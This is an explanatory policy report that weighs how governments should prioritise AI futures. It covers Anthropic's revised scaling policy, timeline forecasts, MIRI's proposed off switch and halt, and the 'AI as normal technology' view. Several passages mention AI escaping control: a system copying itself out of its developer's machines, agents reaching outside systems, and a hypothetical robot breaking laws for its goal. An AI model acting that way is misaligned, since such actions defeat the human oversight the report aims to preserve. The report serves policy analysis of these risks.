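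In a separate explanation, Anthropic (2026) adds that the thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Governments had also acted slowly, and one company might be unable to implement some of the safeguards envisaged for later models on its own. For example, a RAND report on protecting model weights describes its highest security level as currently unattainable.

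Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. A company that declared that a model had crossed a threshold had to pause or pay for expensive safeguards, so it had an incentive not to declare it. Having outsiders decide when a model has crossed a threshold would reduce this problem.

#### Did the commitment hold?

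Anthropic carried out part of its policy in May 2025, when it activated the safeguards it had promised against chemical and biological misuse. It says it developed better safeguards because of the policy. The company could do this alone and at reasonable cost, and it kept those safeguards in the new version of the policy.

Anthropic removed its promise to pause before it reached a clear threshold that would have required it to stop. It wrote in February that the situation it feared, in which it stopped while others went ahead, had not yet arisen. Competition can weaken a commitment before anyone has to keep it, so a regulator that checked only whether companies had broken their current policies would miss this.

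How firm the pledge originally was is somewhat disputed. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version had an exception for an extreme emergency, and the second version broadened it to cover competitors that reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says Anthropic could always revise its policy, but admits that people could easily have thought it was binding itself. One commenter on the LessWrong copy says Anthropic employees told him the company was binding itself, and objects that a promise it can change at any time isn't a commitment.

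That objection is persuasive where the company alone controls the policy. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic must consult a trust that oversees the company and then get its own board's approval before changing the policy, but it may publish the new version on the day it takes effect. Requiring six months' notice would give governments and competitors time to respond.

In the July version, Anthropic still promises to delay its work if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all the relevant competitors have strong safeguards that Anthropic doesn't yet match. Neither condition covers the case that worries the company most, a close race in which some competitors are careless. In that case, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

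Even the definition of a highly capable model has kept changing. In February, it was a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. By July, it was AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that had plausibly helped double the pace of progress. Anthropic says this threshold has been difficult to define. AI would not meet the second criterion if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other obstacles kept overall progress at its old rate.

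#### Was the company right to change it?

A company that paused for six months would probably lose its lead if competitors were only two months behind, so Anthropic's argument about competition has some merit. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the head of Google DeepMind has expressed similar concerns. But if every developer refuses to stop because the others won't, nobody stops, even if they would all prefer a general pause. The argument also ignores how a pause might affect other people. Williams and Freund think it could have been a credible warning that made governments act.

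They nevertheless came to see the update more favourably, because they think openness about real constraints is better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They value the company's new public safety goals and regular risk reports, though it still does most of the grading itself. They also worry that other companies, eleven of which had adopted frameworks of this kind, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding similar reports.

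thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some observers now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. That is too strong, given that Anthropic carried out the cheaper part of its promise. Developers have also paused training in 2026 after their agents reached outside systems. A better conclusion is that governments shouldn't rely on a voluntary promise that would cost a company its competitive position. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks, but a duty to publish one doesn't by itself stop a company from weakening it. For an expensive commitment such as a pause, the condition and the penalty would have to be in a law or a binding agreement that covers competitors too.

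### Dividing effort among the branches

People can also prepare for several branches at once by doing different kinds of work. *Sentient Welfare Across Three Futures* (Dickens, 2026) applies this idea to the welfare of all beings that can feel, including animals. Its three futures are close to the branches in this report, but they depend on when superintelligence arrives rather than on whether AI progress stalls.

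| Future | Work he recommends |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence is a long way off | Moral philosophy, decision theory, basic research on alignment, ordinary animal advocacy |
| It is close, and alignment is on track | Research on making it care about all sentient beings, animal advocacy aimed at AI developers |
| It is close, and alignment is not on track | Campaigns for a pause, safety regulation, alignment research |

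Dickens argues that every plan is a bet, often unstated, on one of these futures. For example, a charity planning a 30-year campaign to change attitudes to farming assumes that society will work in much the same way in 2056. He thinks a community shouldn't bet everything on one future, but that an individual is often better off specialising. In most fields, he says, the benefits of growing expertise outweigh diminishing returns for more than 80,000 hours of work, which is longer than a 40-year career at 2,000 hours a year.

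He does not say how much effort each future should get. Suppose that each doubling of the effort devoted to a future adds a fixed amount of good, *v*, if that future comes about. The best share for each future is then proportional to *p* × *v*, where *p* is its probability. If the probabilities are 30%, 60% and 10%, and the values of *v* are 1, 1 and 6, the products are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6, so the community should put 20% of its effort into the first future and 40% into each of the others. The least likely future gets as much effort as the most likely one because each doubling of effort on it would do six times as much good if it came about.

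The categories overlap more than the table suggests. Commenters on *Sentient Welfare Across Three Futures* point out that AI research assistants could make basic research worthwhile even if little time remains, and that decision theory might help improve the behaviour of a misaligned superintelligence. One adds that an aligned system could still serve people who used it to carry out a coup. Work on preventing the concentration of power therefore belongs among the measures for the second future, even though Dickens doesn't list it.

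## The case for putting loss of control first

Some people who study AI risk want governments to plan for loss of control before the other two scenarios, even if it is the least likely of the three. They argue that it is likely enough to matter, that the harm would be vast and irreversible, that preparation takes a long time, and that few people are working on it.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota say that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence arriving within five years would make it irresponsible for governments not to have plans. But that 5% is the chance that the technology arrives, not that people lose control of it. If one arrival in five led to loss of control, the chance of losing control would be 1%. Their claim also supports having a plan, but it doesn't show that the plan should come first. Governments prepare for rare floods and pandemics without ranking them above everything else.

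The second premise distinguishes loss of control quite clearly from stagnation, since a ministry that misjudges a stall can correct its budget the following year. The distinction from controlled success is less clear, because a dictator with the only obedient superintelligence might also be impossible to remove.

The case for an early start is stronger. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think the research needed to shape the goals of advanced AI reliably could take decades. They also think building the means to shut down dangerous AI projects would probably take months or more, even if world leaders decided on it tomorrow.

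Of the premises behind putting loss of control first, events have most weakened the claim that the problem is neglected. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. But restricting a product is a much smaller step than preparing for a system that has escaped, so the problem is still partly neglected.

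### Probability times leverage

These premises affect the priority of a branch through the same kind of product that divided effort among Dickens's three futures. A branch's claim on the next unit of effort is

P(branch) × leverage

where leverage is how much good that unit does, given that the branch comes about. The first premise concerns the probability. The other three raise the leverage, because success is worth more when the stakes are high, early money achieves more when preparation is slow, and a neglected field still has cheap opportunities.

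The rule needs a slightly different reading for loss of control. Prevention always has zero leverage once control has been lost, so the probability has to be the chance that control will be lost unless somebody does more to prevent it. Leverage then depends on how many of those cases the extra effort would prevent.

Suppose a government has another £10 million to spend. The numbers below are invented.

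| Branch | Probability | Leverage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | 35% | 2 | 0.70 |
| Controlled success | 55% | 3 | 1.65 |
| Loss of control | 10% | 20 | **2.00** |

Loss of control comes first although it is the least likely scenario. Its leverage is 20 because it would do 1,000 units of harm, and £10 million of alignment research would prevent it in 2% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. If the research prevented only 1.5%, the leverage would be 15, probability times leverage would fall to 1.5, and controlled success would come first. Nobody can measure the effect of the research precisely enough to tell 2% from 1.5%.

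Leverage falls as the best opportunities run out, so ranking a branch first is a reason to give it the next sum of money, but not the whole budget.

### Where the probabilities come from

Nobody has records of past losses of control to calculate a rate from, so estimates of the probability come from surveys, forecasting sites and models. Most of these sources estimate when very capable AI will arrive, which is only part of what a planner needs.

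The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. It counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

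The AI Futures Project expects its own milestone, the "automated coder", much sooner. This is an AI so valuable that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The team's dates were slightly earlier still in the next update, in August.

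Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives his own forecast and compares several others. The table adds the dates that Metaculus showed in July 2026.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
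| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Ord | AI that could take over if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific progress | 2038 |
| Superforecasters on the panel | AGI, strictly defined | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts on the panel | AGI, strictly defined | 2050, if before 2100 |

Some of the 22-year range is due to differences in definition. A system could write all of a company's software and still be unable to run a law firm. But Kokotajlo's 2030 system and the panel's 2050 one are defined similarly enough that most of the 20-year gap between them must be real disagreement.

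Recent results suggest that the panel has been too cautious about the near future. Its median expert expected the best AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. While the survey was still open, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. That doesn't show that the panel is wrong about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted that year's progress about as well as people who expected it later. Someone can forecast test scores accurately and still think the scores are weak evidence of when AI will replace most workers.

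In May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The experts' median answer depended heavily on how fast AI progresses before 2030.

| Progress before 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These estimates differ slightly from the probability of losing control, because they include a war or an engineered plague that obedient AI made possible and leave out a takeover in which nearly everyone survives. They are still probably the best available guide to what a broad group of experts believes. Barnett and Scher hold the very different view that loss of control is the default outcome if superintelligence arrives soon.

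The gap is wide enough to reverse the ranking. With the invented leverage of 20, loss of control ranks first at a probability of 10% but last at 2%, where probability times leverage is only 0.4.

### Does an early arrival deserve more effort?

Planners must also choose which arrival dates to prepare for. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks most people in the field should focus on short timelines. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Broad Timelines*, he puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five.

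He also thinks effort does more good if AI arrives early, because fewer people would have time to help. Planning would be easier because less would change before AI arrived, and he finds that thinking about the near future keeps people's thinking concrete. He also expects early arrival to be riskier, which leaves more risk to remove. He says work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes early.

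Timing is another reason to put loss of control first. Suppose 100 researchers think AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in ten. If it hasn't arrived after five, all 100 will spend the next five years preparing for the later date. To give each date the same 500 person-years, they have to spend all of the first five years on the early one. This argument applies to research that people can postpone, but not to training new scientists or negotiating a difficult treaty, which may take all ten years however many people join at the end.

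#### Forethought's estimates

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes part of this. Forethought, a research organisation, separates two ways of improving the long-term future:

takeover impact = reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = increase in that value × chance of avoiding a takeover

Preventing loss of control belongs to the first kind, and preventing an AI-enabled coup belongs to the second. People who argue for short timelines usually discuss how much they could reduce the risk. Forethought argues that they also need to ask how good the future would be if they succeeded. Surviving an AI takeover attempt in 2027 is worth less if a general then uses obedient AI to seize power.

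The authors compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They assume that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible, and that the world must pass four hurdles to reach one. Each probability below assumes that there has been no takeover and the world has passed the earlier hurdles. Each cell lists two authors' estimates, Mia's first and then Will's.

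| Hurdle | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76%; 80.1% | 80%; 86.5% | 75%; 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or engineered pandemic | 97%; 98.5% | 96%; 97% | 95%; 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57%; 16% | 65%; 19.5% | 55%; 13.7% |
| They reflect well and bargain successfully with others | 50%; 34.5% | 55%; 41.6% | 40%; 40.1% |
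| Value of the future, as published | 0.21; 0.044 | 0.27; 0.068 | 0.14; 0.043 |

Mia's 76% shows how the authors reason. If AI research is automated by 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over all other countries, with a 22% chance that a small group then takes over. She gives China a 10% chance of the advantage, with a 50% chance of the same result. The total risk is

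0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50 ≈ 0.24

She thinks a small group in the United States would find a takeover much harder by 2045, but she raises her estimate of China's chance of having the advantage to 50%. She rates the 2035 world as the best of the three because she fears a hasty, chaotic transition in the 2027 world and Chinese dominance in the 2045 one.

By Mia's figures, the future is worth 29% more with a 2035 arrival than with a 2027 one, and by Will's it is worth 54% more. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world. The published figures also make the future worth more with a 2035 arrival than with a 2045 one, by 93% for Mia and 58% for Will. Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, which reduces her 93% to about 75% but doesn't change the order of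 the three dates.

If advanced AI arrives later, money and staff also have more time to grow. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which pays for much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would be 2.1 to 6 times as large in 2035 as in 2027. But governments would also have more time to notice the danger, so each additional researcher might matter less.

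The resulting advice differs by audience. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably focus on short timelines. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because new organisations can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two, while later funders may be able to hire many human-level AI researchers. For people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover, Forethought tentatively recommends dates around 2045, because the world is more likely to have avoided takeover on that timeline.

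So Forethought agrees with Greenblatt about many of the people he is addressing. They still disagree, mostly about donors and work on what happens after a successful transition. Greenblatt finds the case for longer timelines most persuasive for that work.

The estimates only weakly support anything more precise. The authors call several of their inputs illegible guesses and say they might have ranked 2027 first had they done the exercise on another day. Their most useful result is the reminder to multiply by the value of what one saves, though even that depends on a moral judgement. A health minister who aims to keep people alive might value survival equally in 2027 and 2035, which would remove the 30–50% penalty for short timelines.

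#### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord thinks it is usually a mistake to choose between short and long timelines. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. He keeps the range this wide because well-informed people disagree, and anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that most of them are wrong. He adds that many of those people are very unsure themselves. Kokotajlo, for example, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI as good as top experts, but gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. His 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

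Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term, which gives the technology a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of being wrong.

He warns officials against two misuses of this uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for experts to agree, which may not happen until there is only time for a hurried reaction.

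Ord wants governments to hedge more against the early arrival of transformative AI, but he worries that AI safety specialists may already be betting on it. By 2035, China might lead in chips, different companies might be ahead, and high unemployment might have made strict regulation popular. A campaign built around today's company executives would then have lost much of its value. Slow projects also deserve more attention than they get from people who expect transformative AI soon. A book takes about five years to have an effect, but Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five, so the book would probably be in time.

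Someone can accept all of Greenblatt's claims about leverage and still reach Ord's conclusion by giving short timelines a lower probability. Suppose effort does twice as much good if AI arrives within five years as it does if AI arrives later. If the chance of arrival within five years is 50%, short timelines score 0.5 × 2 = 1 and longer ones score 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the chance is 20%, the scores are 0.4 and 0.8. Greenblatt and Ord use somewhat different milestones, but the difference in their probabilities alone could explain most of their disagreement.

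In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord also criticises people for choosing the plan they would least regret instead of the one that would do the most good. For example, a donor might fund only work that assumes short timelines, only because they fear looking foolish if AI arrives in 2028.

### MIRI's four scenarios and the proposed halt

Barnett and Scher belong to MIRI's technical governance team, and they speak for the team, not the whole institute. They think the default course of AI development is very likely to end in catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Their four scenarios describe how governments might respond:

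- **Off Switch and Halt:** countries build the means to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere, then use them to halt frontier development.
- **US National Project:** the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development worldwide.
- **Light-Touch:** private companies continue with little government interference, much as they did in 2025.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** rival powers slow each other down by threatening to attack AI projects, as in MAIM.

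They rate each scenario for four dangers.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in, such as permanent tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher argue for a halt largely by ruling out the alternatives. In the Light-Touch scenario, companies race each other, foreign governments steal their models, and developers release systems that could help terrorists make biological weapons. Barnett and Scher don't expect defences to keep up. They also expect governments to step in once AI affects the military balance, so the scenario probably wouldn't last.

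A US National Project would have to do seven difficult things: keep its lead, keep AI away from terrorists, avoid war, overcome technical limits, avoid building misaligned AI, turn better AI into a decisive advantage, and prevent a power grab at home. If each had an independent 80% chance of success, the project would manage all seven about 21% of the time. A threat of sabotage might provide more time, but only while rivals could clearly see and reach each other's projects.

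Barnett and Scher ask governments to build an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions that would make it possible to halt AI. They don't ask for an immediate halt, because too few people agree that one is necessary. Someone who doubts that AI will become misaligned could still support the off switch, since the monitoring it involves would also help against terrorists and stolen models.

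If governments used the switch, they might first deal with an emergency, such as a system that had copied itself out of its developer's machines. A pause of months or years would follow while countries worked out a more durable arrangement. The United States might pause alone and negotiate in the meantime if it had a long lead, but with a short lead it would have to stop at the same time as China. The final stage would be a moratorium that could last for decades, until researchers had good reason to think they could proceed safely.

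Inspectors would mainly watch advanced chips, since few companies can make them and large clusters are hard to hide. This would become less effective over time. At the rate of algorithmic progress that the OECD cites, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 156 in four years. Governments would have to watch ever smaller clusters or restrict some AI research, as Barnett and Scher recognise. They also ask how far dangerous models could spread before an off switch became impossible. Both problems are good reasons to start building the switch early.

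They cite as precedents the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. They admit that neither is a close match. AI would be making money and strengthening armies until development had to stop, and inspectors would find it hard to distinguish dangerous computing from ordinary computing.

The ratings make the halt look safer than it is as a policy. A successful halt would greatly reduce the risk of losing control, but the table's "low" rating excludes the chance that countries fail to agree or that the agreement breaks down. If a moratorium had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 40% chance of lasting 30 years. Barnett and Scher name political and technical feasibility as the assumptions that matter most. Ord considers both a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United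 States and China possible.

They defend their focus on the halt with a version of the probability-times-leverage rule, weighing how likely each scenario is and how far work within it would reduce the risk of catastrophe. They conclude that improving the other three scenarios would not reduce that risk much. A reader who thinks alignment is easier than they do would see more leverage in making a national project safer, or in modest regulation of private companies.

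*Enough about AI timelines* also claims that a pause is worth demanding across many timelines, because the demand doesn't depend on exactly how advanced AI has become. This is true of the off switch, which would be useful in 2028 or 2045, but less true of the halt itself. Stopping in 2027 to prevent a system that nobody could have built before 2045 might mean forgoing 18 years of better medicine and higher incomes.

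### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

If the survival of all future generations is at stake, even a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them can outweigh the benefits of any ordinary public spending. Anyone who can describe a large enough disaster could then claim the whole budget to prevent it, so critics reasonably conclude that the calculation is flawed.

The case for preparing for loss of control doesn't need numbers like these. The panel's median expert gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is rapid. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, such a catastrophe would kill at least 820 million people. A programme that prevented one in a hundred of these catastrophes would save an expected

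0.01 × 0.01 × 820,000,000 = 82,000 lives

without counting anyone not yet born. With slow progress the chance is 0.08%, and the same programme would save about 6,600. Either result could justify a large programme.

The objection still applies to the second 0.01 in that calculation. Experts have at least estimated the chance of a catastrophe, but nobody has good evidence that a particular programme would prevent one catastrophe in a hundred. If it prevented one in a million, it would save about eight lives in the rapid case. Planners should therefore ask how a programme would work and what early results would show that it was failing. They should be most suspicious when the argument for a programme relies on the size of the possible loss instead of evidence that the money would help.

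### Effort in the worst cases

Another objection is that effort may be futile where the danger is greatest. If AI is very hard to align and superintelligence arrives next year, another £10 million of research may change nothing. In other cases, developers would have solved the problem without help.

Suppose a programme doubles the odds that people keep control.

| Chance of keeping control without the programme | Chance with it | Gain in percentage points |
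|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

The programme does by far the most good where the outcome was in doubt. This weakens Greenblatt's claim that riskier worlds offer more leverage, because leverage would rise with risk only up to a point and then fall.

Barnett and Scher can reply that pessimism about alignment is a reason to work on a halt, because governments can stop a project without knowing how to make it safe. This holds if there is time to build the off switch. On the view that alignment is hopeless and superintelligence is a year away, even working on a halt would achieve little, and helping people in the other branches would do more good.

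### Harm from emergency powers

A government that can find and close any large AI project can also close one run by a competitor or a critic. An international body with that power could be hard to remove, and a false alarm could shut down services that people need. These dangers exist even if AI never comes close to escaping human control.

The powers might also outlast the government that created them. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. If a parliament carefully designed an inspection system in 2027, a much less careful president could control it ten years later.

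Barnett and Scher answer that a shared off switch is the least dangerous way to carry out a global halt. No single government would control it under a treaty that bound every country equally, whereas a successful US National Project would let one country dictate terms to the rest. They also want different levels of intervention, so that officials could respond to a small danger without stopping everything. They list protection against illegitimate use as a research problem, and their table still shows a medium risk of harmful lock-in for the halt.

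That comparison is persuasive for someone who has already decided on a halt, but a government that is still deciding also has to count the harm in the other branches. In the £10 million example, loss of control scored 2.00 and controlled success 1.65. Suppose the money would go on new emergency powers, and that abuse and false alarms would do 0.4 units of harm if either of the other branches came about. Those branches have a combined probability of 90%, so the expected harm is 0.36 and the score for loss of control falls to 1.64, just below controlled success.

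Some preparations, such as alignment research, backup power for hospitals and a practised procedure for isolating one data centre, give nobody much power over political opponents. A government could fund those first, and require a court or legislature to approve broader powers each time it wanted to use them.

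## The case for planning first for ordinary, slower change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should plan first for AI that changes society gradually. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades while people and organisations stay in control. They regard this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

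Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, though some readers take their view as a prediction that progress will stall. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they find it strange that interest in their view surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, because they would expect slow effects even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. The future they describe therefore fits controlled success, not stagnation. It is also close to the combination of capable AI and low adoption that the UK's 2026 scenarios leave out.

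### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four steps that people often treat as one. *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns those methods into products. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work. Faster invention doesn't remove the delays in the later steps.

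The software company Epic supplied hospitals with a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it predicted in testing were ones doctors had already spotted. After an experience like this, a hospital has good reason to test the next tool slowly, however capable the underlying model is.

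Electricity was slow for a different reason. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, it had little visible effect on productivity. The large gains came only after owners redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

The number of people who use AI is also a poor guide to its economic effect. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, which raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of the range imply a gain of 25% in the hours when people used it:

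productivity gain = share of hours × gain in those hours = 3.5% × 25% = 0.875%

If a new model doubled the gain in those hours and nobody used AI more often, the total would rise to 1.75%. To reach 8.75% with the old model, workers would have to use it in 35% of their hours, and most of them would need to reorganise their work to do that.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people will stay in control because organisations decide how much power to give an AI system. If a robot broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster, its owner would shut it down long before letting it run a factory. Companies can audit and monitor systems, limit their access to what each task requires and make their actions reversible. More and more human work would consist of instructing and supervising AI.

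They expect careless companies to lose out to their competitors. The robotaxi company Cruise, for example, had a worse safety record than Waymo and fell behind after losing its licence. But they acknowledge that market forces did much less to make social media safe, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. This is a large omission, because a general who fears losing a war may hand over decisions to AI that a bank never would.

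### Why they would put resilience first

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that experts will ever agree on whether AI is a normal technology or a potential superintelligence that people can't control. They don't think probabilities can settle the question, because nobody has the records or models needed to soundly estimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. They therefore want policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

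Their next premise is that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI is normal. They mainly mean *nonproliferation*, which limits who has dangerous AI capabilities through export controls, licences or bans on open-weight models. If AI is normal, most of the danger comes from people who use it for crime, surveillance or their own enrichment. Restricting AI to a few companies would give those companies more power. It would also leave many products dependent on the same model, so one flaw could affect them all, much as worms once spread through computers running Microsoft Windows.

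The last premise is that resilience helps on either view. Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover, through defences spread across many institutions. The essay divides resilience measures into four groups.

| Group | Examples | If superintelligence is coming |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger society | A free press, fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Knowledge and skills | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government | Still useful |
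| Specific defences | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers | Still useful |
| Wider access to AI | Open models, more competition, several regulators instead of one | Could make it harder to control |

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should put resilience first and reject nonproliferation. But they acknowledge that wider access to AI would help only if AI is a normal technology, so they recommend that governments pursue wider access cautiously and prepare to change course.

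### Two ways to protect a hospital

Suppose a new AI model can find unknown flaws in hospital software and write programs that exploit them. Under nonproliferation, the developer would sell it only to vetted customers and guard the weights against theft. This works as long as criminals can't get a similar model from someone else. The Government Office for Science found that open-weight models recently took about three months to catch up, so the protection might be brief.

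Training the model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether a marketer or a criminal will send it. Similarly, the hospital's security staff and an attacker might use the same words to ask a model to look for flaws.

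Planning for resilience means assuming that criminals will eventually get the model. Software suppliers use AI to find and repair flaws before criminals find them, while hospitals separate their networks, keep backups and practise working without computers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that for years automated tools have found software flaws faster than people can. Anyone could download these tools, yet they came to be used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Defenders coped much less well with the earlier spread of internet worms and viruses, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

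Resilience fails if nobody installs the repairs. Suppose 1,000 hospitals have a flaw and each month 10% of those still exposed repair it. If restrictions keep the model from criminals for three months, the number exposed when they get it is

1,000 × 0.9³ = 729

If 40% of those still exposed made the repair each month, only 216 of the 1,000 would be exposed when the three-month delay ended. If none did, the delay would protect nobody beyond those three months. With no delay, all 1,000 would be exposed on the first day, however quickly they worked. Restrictions and resilience are therefore more useful together than they seem when contrasted.

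The example also reveals a tension in the normal-technology view, because the slow diffusion that gives workers time to adjust also delays defences. A criminal can use a new model immediately, as Kapoor and Narayanan recognise, but a hospital has to find the money, test the repair and train its staff. That delay is a good reason to start early, but governments still shouldn't assume the defences will be ready in time.

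### The exchange with Thompson

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson, who belongs to neither camp, assessed the thesis in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). He calls the essay one of the wisest pieces he has read about AI and accepts that the economy so far fits it. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and radiologists, whom many people had expected AI to replace, had rising employment and pay.

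Thompson then asks what would follow if the thesis were wrong. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to build better versions of itself by 2028. Thompson observes that cars changed the world but didn't turn themselves into fighter jets. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, who replied on 21 May, he also argues that AI produces dangers its developers don't foresee, which could justify "extraordinary" rules that stop companies from selling some products.

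Kapoor and Narayanan agree with Thompson that AI makes misuse a serious risk, that the transition won't be smooth by default, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are in real danger. They disagree with him mainly about what governments should do. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention more extraordinary the more it relies on harms that haven't yet happened, restricts people who wouldn't cause them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't rule out such interventions, but think they need a stronger justification.

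Voluntary testing before release ranks low on this scale, and Kapoor and Narayanan say it could give defenders more time. They regard chip export controls as modest. Licensing every new model or banning open weights would rank much higher. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of extraordinary measures where they would stop, because each new technology could become a reason for more government power. The US order of June 2026 restricting access to two Anthropic models was closer to what Kapoor and Narayanan feared than to voluntary testing.

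Their best historical example is encryption. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later relaxed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. This shows that a government can exaggerate the danger of a technology, but it doesn't show that any government is doing so with AI.

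Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their plan would be hard to carry out. A president acting alone can restrict a few companies, but resilience requires legislators, agencies and thousands of organisations to cooperate. They say the federal government is not known for its competence at such work. Even measures that both camps support, such as transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, had led to no concrete federal action. Someone who wants restrictions could fairly reply that a plan the government can't carry out is no alternative. But a government that relied on restrictions alone would leave society unprepared if a cheaper training method made them ineffective.

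### An attacker more capable than its defenders

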